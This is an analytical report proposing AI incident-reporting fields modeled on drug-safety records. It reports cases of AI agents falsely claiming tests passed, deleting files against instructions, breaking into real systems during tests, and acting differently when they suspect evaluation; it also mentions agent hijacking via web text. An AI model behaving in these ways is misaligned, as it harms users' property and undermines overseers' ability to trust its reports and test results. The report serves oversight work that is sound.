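A report that identifies a model by its alias must also say when the incident happened. Anthropic's *Mendapatkan Model* ("Get a model") describes a tool that converts an alias into a specific model identifier. An agency that uses such a tool in December will learn which model the alias points to then, which may not be the model it pointed to in October. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked when "gpt-4o" had started to point to a particular snapshot. A public history of every alias would answer such questions without access to anyone's logs, but it would not show which model a router had picked.

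The batch studies are the best argument against requiring the snapshot at the outset. If European reports had needed a batch number to be valid, about four-fifths of the suspect biologics in the study by Vermeer and colleagues would not have qualified. Many AI users would be unable to provide a snapshot, since some products never display it. *Traceability of biologicals* identifies reporting by patients and doctors as the weakest step in tracing a drug, because people copy the details by hand. It recommends more electronic exchange of data as the long-term solution. AI services have an advantage because the request passes through computers that can record the snapshot automatically.

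In drug reporting, the organisation that has the information is also responsible for identifying the product precisely. Under E2B(R3), reporters can use their own name for a drug, but companies should supply the authorisation number and the holder's name for their own suspect products. An equivalent rule for AI would make developers responsible for identifying their model snapshots, and deployers responsible for identifying their prompts, tools and settings.

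This arrangement depends on companies that may prefer a particular answer. Halden would look better if the fault lay in a snapshot it had already withdrawn or in the agency's system prompt, and the agency would rather blame Halden. Keeping each company's entry separate makes any disagreement visible, and a regulator could ask for the original log in a serious enough case.

The log may also no longer exist, because some companies delete conversations quickly for privacy. A developer should therefore look up the snapshot as soon as a report arrives, even if it plans to investigate later. If the snapshot is missing, a null flavor would show whether Halden had searched without success (ASKU) or nobody had asked (NASK). If Halden masks the snapshot (MSK), perhaps because the model is unreleased, it could at least give the model a stable code so that reports about the same model can be matched.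 Drug companies do this for products still in trials.

"An AI deleted my photos" is too vague even for this approach, because nobody would know whose logs to search. A reasonable minimum would be a name or description that leads to at least one organisation able to look up the episode. "The assistant on my bank's website" would be enough, even if the customer has no idea who made the model. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the user would have to look up the episode, and the name of the downloaded file would be a good start.

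### Live use, internal use and tests

The last field in the table, the setting of the run, affects what an assessor can learn from a case. If a model lies to a customer who wants a refund, the case shows that the model lies in ordinary use. If a researcher gives the model a goal it can reach only by lying, the same lie shows that the model can lie under pressure. Both cases are worth reporting, but an analyst who counted them together could badly overestimate how often the model lies to customers.

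E2B(R3) uses two fields for a similar distinction. The type of report (C.1.3) can be spontaneous, from a study, other, or not available to the sender. "Other" means the sender knows the type, but it is neither spontaneous nor from a study. If the case comes from a study, the sender also gives the study type (C.5.4), which can be a clinical trial, individual patient use, or another kind of study such as intensive monitoring. Individual patient use includes "compassionate use", in which a doctor gives a patient an unapproved drug outside a trial, usually because nothing else has worked.

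An AI record would need to distinguish at least three settings: live use by the public or by customers, internal use by the developer's own staff, and a test built to elicit the behavior. Internal use of an unreleased model is a little like compassionate use, because people are using an unapproved product for a real purpose rather than to study it. The comparison is limited because compassionate use is for patients who have no satisfactory alternative treatment, and a software engineer at an AI company has plenty of other models to choose from.

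A report should record the setting and how the report came about in separate fields. C.1.3 can combine the two because a drug case from a study normally involves a patient taking part in that study. In AI, however, an automated monitor that checks every conversation can find a case in live use, and an employee who happens to read a test log can report a case unprompted.

A test can reach real people, as the UK AI Security Institute's did, so reporters should never use "test" to mean "harmless". If the tester switched off safety filters, as the institute had, the reporter should record that too. Otherwise, a reader might assume that the model would behave the same way for a paying customer.

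Some runs fit none of the three settings neatly. The OpenAI model that tried to stop every process on its machine did so during a replay of earlier internal sessions. The tasks came from real work, but the run was a test, though not one designed to provoke this behavior. "Other", with a sentence of explanation, would describe it better than any of the three settings. A developer might also be tempted to call an embarrassing case a test. The record should therefore include the facts behind the label, such as who set the task, whether the tools were real or simulated, and whether anyone was relying on the result.

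## The event: recording the prompt, the output and the expected behavior

J.K.'s email about Tarvolin met the event criterion with two words, "felt dizzy". J.K. didn't need to explain why this was a problem, because dizziness is unwelcome whatever the patient was doing. Many AI reports do need that explanation. For example, "The assistant deleted a folder" could describe a serious mistake or a correctly completed task, depending on what the user had asked for.

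### How the drug record describes an event

Block E.i has a separate entry for each event. The table fills one in for J.K., based on EMA's edition of the E2B guide.

| Field | Contents | Required? | Entry for J.K. |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.i.1 | The reporter's own words, up to 250 characters | No | "felt dizzy" |
| E.i.2.1b | The closest MedDRA code | Yes | Code for dizziness |
| E.i.3.1 | Whether the event was the reporter's main concern, and whether it was serious | No | Main concern, not serious |
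| E.i.3.2 | The six seriousness criteria | Yes | NI for all six |
| E.i.4, E.i.5 | Start and end dates | No | NASK |
| E.i.7 | Outcome | Yes | Unknown |
| E.i.8 | Whether a health professional confirmed the event | No | False |
| E.i.9 | Country where the event occurred | No | Left out |

"False" in the confirmation field means only that no health professional has confirmed the dizziness; J.K. may still have had it. The country of the event is separate from the reporter's country because a patient can fall ill in Italy and tell a doctor in France.

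The guide requires the sender's code for the event but not the reporter's words on which the code is based. The narrative, which every report must have, partly compensates because it should include the reporter's own phrases. Under EMA's text of E2D(R1), every ICSR should also include the reporter's exact terms or an accurate translation.

Company staff may ask a reporter for more detail, but they should not fill gaps with guesses. If a Norvane employee changed "felt dizzy" to "low blood pressure", the record would contain a diagnosis that J.K. never made. Norvane can still suggest low blood pressure in the sender's diagnosis field (H.3) and explain why in the sender's comments (H.4), where readers know that the opinion is the company's.

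AI reports need the same separation. Suppose a programmer writes, "It told me the tests passed, but it never ran them." The developer might call this a hallucination and a critic a lie, but both labels assume something about why the model did it. The record should keep the programmer's sentence and note who chose each label.

A valid drug-safety report must describe at least one event, but it doesn't have to prove what caused it. Similarly, a user who finds her photos missing after an AI assistant tidied her disk could report that the assistant deleted them, even if the disk might have failed. But she would have to name the action she suspects, because "My photos are gone" gives only an outcome, as does a drug report that mentions a death but no illness.

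### What the model did and what it should have done

For AI, the event could be an observed action or output together with the expectation it broke. This definition extends the drug model by analogy and has not been adopted.

Developers already describe some misbehavior by comparing it with what the model was expected to do. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) defines the model's unsanctioned actions as those that "went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation". The model was supposed to break into the simulated network, so the misbehavior was using similar techniques against real organizations.

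"Expected" can mean either required by a standard or predicted. A teacher expects pupils to do their homework, but may also expect, from experience, that some of them won't. An AI report needs a standard to show that something went wrong, whereas a drug label mainly provides predictions. If Tarvolin's label lists dizziness, J.K.'s dizziness is expected, but it is still an adverse event.

An AI model's behavior can be compared with four baselines. The table illustrates them with Trip Helper, the imaginary travel agency assistant that runs on Halden's Petrel 3.

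| Baseline | Example | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | "Show me flights, but don't book anything" | Standard | Can be vague, or ask for something the model should refuse |
| Deployer's policy | No refunds more than 24 hours after booking | Standard | Customers may be unable to see it |
| Developer's published behavior specification | The model should admit when it has not finished a task | Standard | Broad wording leaves room for dispute |
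| Behavior disclosed in a system card | In tests, Petrel 3 sometimes made purchases without asking | Prediction | Does not show what the model should have done |

A report should be valid if it names any of the three standards. The standards can conflict, for instance when a customer asks for a refund on the third day and Trip Helper refuses. The refusal breaks the customer's instruction but follows the agency's policy. The customer can't be expected to know the policy, so her report should still be valid, and the agency can add the policy that explains the refusal. An assessor would probably then close the case. To prevent later disputes, the agency and Halden should cite the version of the policy or specification in force on the day of the event.

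Whether an event counts should not depend on the system card. Otherwise, Halden could exempt unapproved purchases from reporting by publishing one sentence about them. The card could help determine how urgent a report is, as labelling does for drugs, but only if its disclosure is specific enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses test incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems, one of which is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It says earlier system cards had described both problems.

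By the drug standard, a general warning about harmful actions would not make a break-in at a real company expected, because the warning is much less specific than the event. Under E2D(R1), a company also should not automatically treat a reaction as expected for its own product because the label describes it for the whole class of drugs. By the same reasoning, a notice that all language models make mistakes would not make it expected that a particular model invents drug doses.

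### Four events that test the definition

Factual errors are the most difficult case. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, it has produced an output and broken the user's expectation of a correct answer, so the error meets the definition, but almost nobody would want a database of wrong dates. The definition needs to exclude ordinary errors, as Cattell and colleagues' work on flaws suggests, except those that are unacceptable even once, such as recommending a lethal dose of a medicine.

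A report of a refusal has to include the request, at least in outline, and the reason the model should have granted it. The output alone rarely shows whether the refusal was a mistake, since "I can't help with that" could be a reply to someone who wants to poison a neighbour or to a nurse who needs the maximum safe dose of a painkiller.

The coding assistant that claimed to have run tests is a clearer case, because it broke both an instruction and any reasonable standard of honesty. But the reporter also has to state that no tests ran, because someone who read only the conversation would think the answer was satisfactory.

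A deletion the user had forbidden is the easiest event to classify. In September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the user had explicitly told it to modify only a test copy. The evidence is press coverage, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the deletion as an allegation, but if the account is right, the agent broke a clear instruction.

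The event is separate from its explanation and is the same whether the model, the harness or the user's setup failed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another elsewhere. An agent that empties what looks like part of a copy can therefore destroy the originals.

An expectation can also be obvious without anyone stating it, such as the expectation that an AI asked to renumber pages will not delete them. In November, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that Baude recovered them from Dropbox's version history. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent's apology,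 in which it blamed its "own carelessness". A report should quote the apology as part of the output, but not record carelessness as the cause.

### Whether the minimum should include the prompt

The main reason to require the prompt is that the same output can be obedience or misbehavior, depending on the instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. A reader who saw only the attacks might conclude that the models had chosen to hack strangers. The instructions do not fully excuse the models, but they change the investigator's question to whether the models had reason to notice that the targets were real.

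There are three good arguments against requiring the exact prompt. Many users could not supply it because they have closed the window, deleted the conversation or lost access to their account. Prompts often contain private material, such as medical histories, passwords or an employer's unreleased code. And a long agent run may have no single prompt. The agent starts with one instruction, receives corrections over several hours, and reads web pages, files and messages from other agents, any of which could have influenced what it did.

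These are arguments against requiring a transcript, but they hardly apply to a short description. The minimum could require a description of what the model was asked to do, with the full transcript optional. If nobody asked for anything in particular, the reporter would describe what the model was working on at the time. The table applies this distinction to Trip Helper's unwanted booking.

| Part of the event | Minimum, in the customer's words | Full record |
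|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "I asked it to show me flights and said not to book." | Every instruction, including the system prompt, with times |
| Output or action | "It booked one anyway." | Exact messages, tool calls and the airline's confirmation |
| Expected behavior | "It should have left the booking to me." | The instruction, plus the relevant policy and specification |

The requirement adds little work because reporters often say what they expected when they describe the prompt. "I told it to change only the test copy, and it deleted my real files" covers all three rows in one sentence. A false description would be hard to detect without the log, but so would a false claim by J.K. to have felt dizzy.

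*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter precedent from medicine. It proposes a way for hospitals to review errors and near misses involving AI tools used by their staff. The proposal adapts surgeons' morbidity and mortality conferences, which reconstruct cases that went badly to change practice rather than assign blame. The minimum intake includes the input, the output and the "expected safe output", along with the tool, the context, the user's role, the action taken, the actual or potential harm, and how someone detected the problem. The expected output can be a correct answer, a clarifying question, a referral or a refusal. The form also has a field for a guideline or study that supports the reporter's view of what was unsafe.

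One of the five illustrative cases shows why the input matters. A patient reported taking methotrexate daily, as an outside pill bottle stated, although the correct schedule was weekly. The AI tool accepted the bottle's instructions. Without the input, the tool would appear to have made up the daily dose, and an investigator might miss that it had actually failed to flag a dangerous instruction.

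Reviewers then classify each case by what exposed the weakness, how the tool or workflow produced the risk, how care was affected and what the hospital should change. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications in the five cases, but this was a weak test because the cases were prepared examples and the clinicians' initials match those of two co-authors.

Mui and colleagues ask for more information than a public reporting system could, but their process allows for gaps. The input field accepts source data or clinical information as well as a literal prompt. If the logs are missing or nobody can reproduce the output, the reviewers record this as a limitation and continue. Their framework excludes patients' own use of consumer chatbots. Records of that use are likely to be poorer, which is a reason for a public minimum to accept a description instead of exact records.

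E2B(R3) allows 250 characters for the reporter's words, which would fit the sentence about the test copy, and up to 100,000 for the narrative. A long agent run would exceed that limit and need an attachment. Under the guide, the sender must include the attached document in the message, not link to a copy elsewhere. The same rule would suit AI transcripts, because the user or the company could delete a conversation page on the developer's site. The guide also lets a sender transmit an attachment later, so a missing transcript need not delay the report.

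### What a transcript leaves out

A complete transcript of the messages can still omit the model's reasoning. Many models produce written reasoning before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary of it or nothing at all. This reasoning may show that the coding assistant knew it had not run the tests. An investigator would want to read it, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer.

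Reports also often omit the state of the tools. The command that deleted the 48,000 files might look harmless to a reader who did not know that a folder in the test copy led to the originals. An investigator would need a list of the folders and links as they stood before the command ran. In Anthropic's four cases, the written instructions were wrong about the internet connection, so the network settings were essential evidence.

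Transcripts are still worth keeping, because they can reveal events that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. In August 2026 the company found a fourth case, dating from January, which a system that relied only on witnesses' descriptions would not have caught. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

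The record should have separate entries for the visible messages, the hidden reasoning, the tool calls and the state of the tools. Each missing item should have its own null flavor, a code for why the information is missing. If Halden deleted the reasoning before anyone asked for it, a reporter who then asks for it would enter ASKU (asked but unknown). If nobody has looked for the folder list, the entry is NASK (not asked).

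### Masking sensitive evidence

Halden could use MSK, the code for masked information, to submit a transcript without exposing a customer's passport number or the details of a security weakness. The definition in the E2B guide allows for another way to get the masked information. For example, a regulator could read the original at Halden's office.

The drug record can mask a whole field, such as the patient's name, but the guide provides no null flavor for part of a narrative. AI transcripts would need one for individual passages. Each gap could be labeled with the kind of material withheld and the reason, without revealing the material itself. For example, the label could read "Health information, withheld for privacy" without naming the illness.

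Marking the gap also protects against misleading cuts. If the agency removed "don't book anything" from the customer's message without leaving a mark, the booking would look authorised. A mask would show that something was missing but would still hide the instruction the case depends on, so the sender should never mask the minimum description. The sender can withhold a prompt's exact wording if it states what the prompt asked for.

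Masked material may matter a great deal to an assessor's conclusion, and a reader cannot tell how much from the label "masked" alone. In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed two sections, with access to a non-public version for both. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low. However, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

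A mask should therefore come with a statement of how much the hidden material matters, preferably from someone other than the sender. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, explains that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states that any other redactions were unimportant to its conclusions.

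An outside reviewer's independence depends on the terms of access. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, but a company with a veto could have prevented readers from learning about any redactions or changes. In an AI reporting system, the regulator could avoid this problem by receiving the unmasked transcript and masking only the copies it shares.

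## Reproduction status: from giving a drug again to running a prompt again

When the hospital in Lyon stopped Tarvolin, the woman's liver began to recover. Stopping a suspect drug to see whether the reaction ends is a dechallenge, and giving it again to see whether the reaction returns is a rechallenge. A doctor who gave her Tarvolin again might learn a lot about the cause, but might also kill her. Running a prompt again to see whether an AI model repeats its misbehavior usually endangers no one. But the result can be hard to interpret, because the model may act differently the second time even if the first account was true.

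### The codes for stopping and restarting a drug

EMA's edition of the E2B guide has one field for the action taken with each drug and another for recurrence.

| Field | Codes |
|---|---|
| Action taken with the drug (G.k.8) | 0 = unknown; 1 = drug withdrawn; 2 = lower dose; 3 = higher dose; 4 = same dose; 9 = not applicable |
| Recurrence on re-administration (G.k.9.i.4) | 1 = rechallenge done, reaction recurred; 2 = rechallenge done, reaction did not recur; 3 = rechallenge done, outcome unknown; 4 = no rechallenge done |

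An assessor infers a dechallenge from code 1 ("withdrawn") in G.k.8 and the outcome of the event (E.i.7), since E2B has no separate code for it. For the liver failure, "withdrawn" and "recovering" amount to a positive dechallenge. Code 9 in G.k.8 covers patients who died, finished the treatment before the reaction began, or never received the drug, and the narrative should give the details.

The recurrence field is in the drug-event matrix, where Norvane would enter 4 for Tarvolin and liver failure. The field accepts no null flavors, so a sender who does not know whether anyone tried a rechallenge leaves it out, and a missing entry does not show whether anyone asked.

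Both fields are optional, and neither affects whether a report is valid. *Spontaneous adverse drug reactions reported in a thirteen-year pharmacovigilance program* (Montané, Sanz and colleagues, 2024) describes a Catalan hospital programme that has the same four-part minimum and records positive rechallenges only as an additional detail.

### Why a positive rechallenge is rare and convincing

*Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* examined about 3,500 VigiBase reports from Asia. In 52.1% of them, the skin reaction subsided after the patient stopped the medicine. The reaction returned when the patient took the medicine again in only 10 reports (0.3%).

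Rechallenge is rare mainly because it is dangerous. The second reaction can be faster and more severe than the first. *In-Vitro Approaches to Predict and Study T-Cell Mediated Hypersensitivity to Drugs* cites a fatality rate of 51% for positive rechallenges with halothane, a general anaesthetic. According to *Correlation versus Causation?*, a study of the painkiller flupirtine, doctors should attempt a rechallenge only if the patient needs the drug for a serious disease and has no alternative. Of the study's 226 liver cases, 15 included a rechallenge, mostly because patients had restarted the drug without medical supervision. The outcome was known for 14, and the problem returned or got worse in 13. That proportion may be too high, since patients who restarted the drug without trouble had less reason to tell anyone.

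*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) ranks a positive rechallenge among the strongest types of evidence that a drug caused an event, provided the diagnosis is sound. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 1 patient in 100 gets a rash in any given week, whatever they take. A rash in the first week of Belcillin could easily be a coincidence. The chance of coincidental rashes in the first week of two separate courses is 1 in 10,000.

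This calculation assumes that the two weeks are independent, which is wrong for a patient whose skin condition comes and goes. Such conditions also make a positive dechallenge weaker evidence, because the rash might have faded anyway. It is weaker still if the patient was treated for the rash when the drug was stopped.

Even a planned rechallenge can be difficult to interpret. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Alanazi and Alanazi, 2026) describes a 54-year-old man who became depressed two weeks after his daily dose of semaglutide rose from 3 mg to 7 mg. He recovered on antidepressants while still taking 7 mg, so his good mood after he first stopped semaglutide was weak evidence that the drug had caused his depression. With his written consent, his doctors restarted semaglutide two weeks after he stopped it and eventually raised the dose to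 7 mg again. The depression returned, although he was still on the antidepressants. But about a quarter of the earlier drug was still in his body at the restart, and his mood had begun to worsen before the dose went up. Alanazi and Alanazi therefore treat the rechallenge as supportive evidence, not confirmation.

### Rechallenge in causality scales

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, turns ten questions about a case into a score from −4 to 13. According to LiverTox, an American government reference on liver injury from drugs, a score of 9 or more makes a reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". A positive dechallenge adds 1 point. A rechallenge adds 2 points if the reaction returns and subtracts 1 if it does not. If nobody tried a rechallenge, the score stays the same.

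The Tarvolin liver failure would score 4, assuming there are no published reports of earlier cases. It gets 2 points because it followed the drug, 1 because the patient improved after stopping, and 1 because blood tests confirmed the injury. The question about alternative causes adds nothing, since nobody has finished investigating Belcillin or the gallstones. The link is therefore "possible", as the pharmacist also judged. A positive rechallenge would raise the score to 6, or "probable", while a negative one would lower it to 3, which is still "possible".

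In practice, a negative rechallenge does not rule out a drug as the cause either. *Drug induced pancreatitis*, a review of case reports, found eight patients whose pancreatitis did not return when they took the drug again. Two of the eight cases were still rated "probable", and other case reports had implicated seven of the eight drugs.

Other systems rely on an expert's overall judgement instead of points. Hammad and colleagues include the WHO-UMC (World Health Organization and Uppsala Monitoring Centre) system among these. Alanazi and Alanazi rated the semaglutide case "probable" under both approaches, with a Naranjo score of 7. *Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013), from New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, includes recurrence on rechallenge in its criteria for a "certain" link, but only "if it was appropriate" to try a rechallenge.

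Reviewers can disagree even when they use a numerical score. In a Spanish study cited by LiverTox, two reviewers applied the Naranjo scale to 225 suspected liver cases and agreed on only 45%. Regulators act without rechallenges. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* found that positive dechallenges and rechallenges did not generally determine whether a drug's official information changed. They were associated with additions to the list of side effects, but not with new warnings to doctors.

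### What a re-run can establish

A rechallenge helps an assessor decide whether the drug caused the patient's reaction. With an AI model, the assessor can often answer the corresponding question from the log, which records that the model issued the command. A re-run is more useful for estimating how often the model does this, finding out which part of the deployment is responsible, and checking whether a fix worked.

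If there is no log, a re-run can also help show that a screenshot is genuine. If the developer asks its chatbot the question in @quietharbor's screenshot and it again says to stop taking insulin, the screenshot becomes much more believable. If the chatbot gives good advice this time, the screenshot could still be genuine.

As a counterpart to dechallenge, Halden can run the Trip Helper customer's conversation with and without the agency's system prompt. If the unwanted bookings happen only with the prompt, the prompt is probably part of the cause. Unlike a doctor, who cannot return a patient to her condition before the first tablet, Halden can start every run from the same point.

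Examining the product is the one test drug companies have that puts no patient at risk. The E2B guide has codes for whether a tested batch was within specifications or outside them (G.k.10.r). A satisfactory re-run of Petrel 3 does not show that Trip Helper never booked the flight, just as a batch of Tarvolin within specifications does not show that J.K. never felt dizzy.

Re-running a prompt can cause harm. If Trip Helper can still charge the customer's stored card, a successful reproduction buys a second ticket. Anyone who repeats the task in which a Claude Code user reportedly lost 48,000 files should use a disposable copy of the machine. Simulated tools and copies make re-runs safe, but they also change the conditions under which the prompt runs.

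### Why the same prompt can give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an agent, one different token can lead to a different tool call, which may change everything after it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates this random choice from several other sources of variation. The table applies that scheme to Trip Helper.

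| Source of variation | What might differ in a re-run | What would keep it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The model asks a question instead of booking | The same sampling settings and random seed |
| Computation | A busy server produces slightly different probabilities | The same hardware and software, with calculations that do not depend on load |
| Context | The agency has changed the system prompt | A saved copy of everything the model received |
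| Surrounding software | A timeout makes the booking program try again | The same program version and timing |
| Tools and environment | The flight has sold out | Recorded tool results |

A tester can remove the random choice by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token, but the outputs can still vary. In a 2025 experiment reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

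The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first.

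Thinking Machines then used software whose calculations do not depend on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds to do work that the standard version finished in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, an open program for running models. In one test, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

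*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of processors, like batch size, could change a model's answers. Models that reason at length before answering were especially affected, because a tiny early difference can change the reasoning that follows. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these effects are significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

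Users of commercial services control few of these conditions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs still diverged occasionally across thousands of requests to OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds. The model may also have changed under the same name, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI supplies to help users notice. Cattell and colleagues point out that once a company fixes a problem, nobody can reproduce it. If Halden cannot reproduce the October booking in December, that may be because it fixed the fault in November.

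### Models that recognise a test

A re-run can also give a different result because the model suspects it is being tested. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing such suspicions in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

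*SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. Among runs with a hazardous task and visible reasoning, the models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of those with a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model repeatedly acted on feedback. Most of these runs came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not explain this difference, since the tasks that looked most artificial may also have been the easiest to refuse.

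Suspecting a test does not always make a model more careful. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct. It then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured. *SayDo* concludes that suspicion did not appear to affect outcomes systematically.

Counting only the suspicions that models write down probably underestimates how often they suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites written suspicions in about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts from one alignment test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its own tests but treats it as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In a case mentioned by *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined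 to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

A replay of the customer's real conversation should look less like a test than a researcher's invented scenario would, though the model could still recognize it as a test if the payment tool is obviously fake. If the model books the flight again, Halden knows that the behavior can recur. If it doesn't, one more possible reason is that the model recognized the test.

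### How many runs are enough

If a behavior occurs with probability p in each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True rate | 20 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 4% | 56% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

If a behavior occurs in 1% of runs, an engineer who tries 20 times has only about an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 300 runs, the chance rises to about 95%. A 1% rate can matter a great deal in a product with a million sessions a day.

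Repeated failures to reproduce a behavior limit how high its rate could plausibly be. If the behavior never occurs in 100 runs, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is about 3%. When the number of runs without a recurrence is large, dividing 3 by that number closely approximates this limit.

A small number of recurrences also leaves a wide range of plausible rates. If the model repeats the behavior in 2 of 50 runs, the best estimate is 4%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Two or more recurrences in 50 runs would be very unlikely if the true rate were 0.5%, as would two or fewer if it were 14%.

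These calculations depend on independent runs. If Halden uses deterministic software and changes nothing, 100 re-runs will give the same output and count as one observation. Identical outputs help an engineer trace what went wrong in a single run. To estimate a rate, the engineer should keep the original sampling settings and let the random choices vary.

If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the calculations will overstate the chance of reproducing the behavior. Suppose recognition lowered a 1% rate to about 0.6%, the same proportion as the difference in DeepSeek's unsafe runs. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once in 300 runs would fall from 95% to about 84%.

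The rate for one prompt can also differ from the rate in ordinary use. Petrel's old snapshot made an unapproved booking in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. Every customer may have faced the same small risk, or one unusual way of phrasing a request may have caused an unapproved booking every time. In the first case, a 95% chance of seeing another one would require about 30,000 re-runs. In the second, one re-run of the right conversation would be enough.

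### The reproduction fields

The drug codes record only whether the reaction recurred, which suits a test that a patient will probably have at most once. An AI record needs the number of attempts and the conditions of each. The fields below extend the drug record by analogy and are not part of any adopted standard. They describe two imaginary attempts to reproduce Trip Helper's booking.

| Field | Agency's attempt | Halden's attempt |
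|---|---|---|
| Attempted? | Yes | Yes |
| By whom | Agency's technician | Halden's safety team |
| Snapshot | Different: petrel-3-2026-11-20 | Same: petrel-3-2026-10-05 |
| Context | Altered: new system prompt, current flights, simulated payment | Altered: original prompt and recorded flights, but simulated payment |
| Recurrences out of attempts | 0 of 20 | 2 of 50 |

The record should have a separate entry for each set of attempts. Combining these two sets as 2 of 70 would mix different models and prompts. The results also do not necessarily conflict, because even if both versions had a true rate of 4%, the agency would have a 44% chance of not seeing the behavior in 20 runs.

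The first field should distinguish "no" from "unknown", and null flavors can explain any other gaps. If Halden has retired the snapshot, it should say so, or readers may assume that it never tried to rerun the prompt. The context entry should list every known change, including any disabled safety filters, and any sign that the model identified the run as a possible test. Whoever runs the test should decide beforehand what counts as a recurrence. Otherwise, if Trip Helper fills in the payment form but stops before paying, the agency might count that as a recurrence when Halden does not.

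Cattell and colleagues propose that companies keep the examples from accepted reports and retest them periodically, since a later version can bring back an old problem. Each new test could become another entry in the record.

### Whether a valid report should need a reproduction

Security teams often close reports they cannot reproduce, for good reasons. Someone who reports a software vulnerability is claiming that an attacker can exploit a weakness, so a demonstration is the natural evidence. Engineers also need to trigger the fault to find it and to check their repair, and companies that pay for reports have to guard against false or exaggerated ones.

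Some AI reporting programs apply the same reasoning. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced rewards for reports of safety problems in its products. One category covers third-party text, such as text on a web page, that hijacks a user's agent. The hijacking must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement gives no rate for its other categories of agent misbehavior, although ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* describes consistent reproduction as a general requirement.

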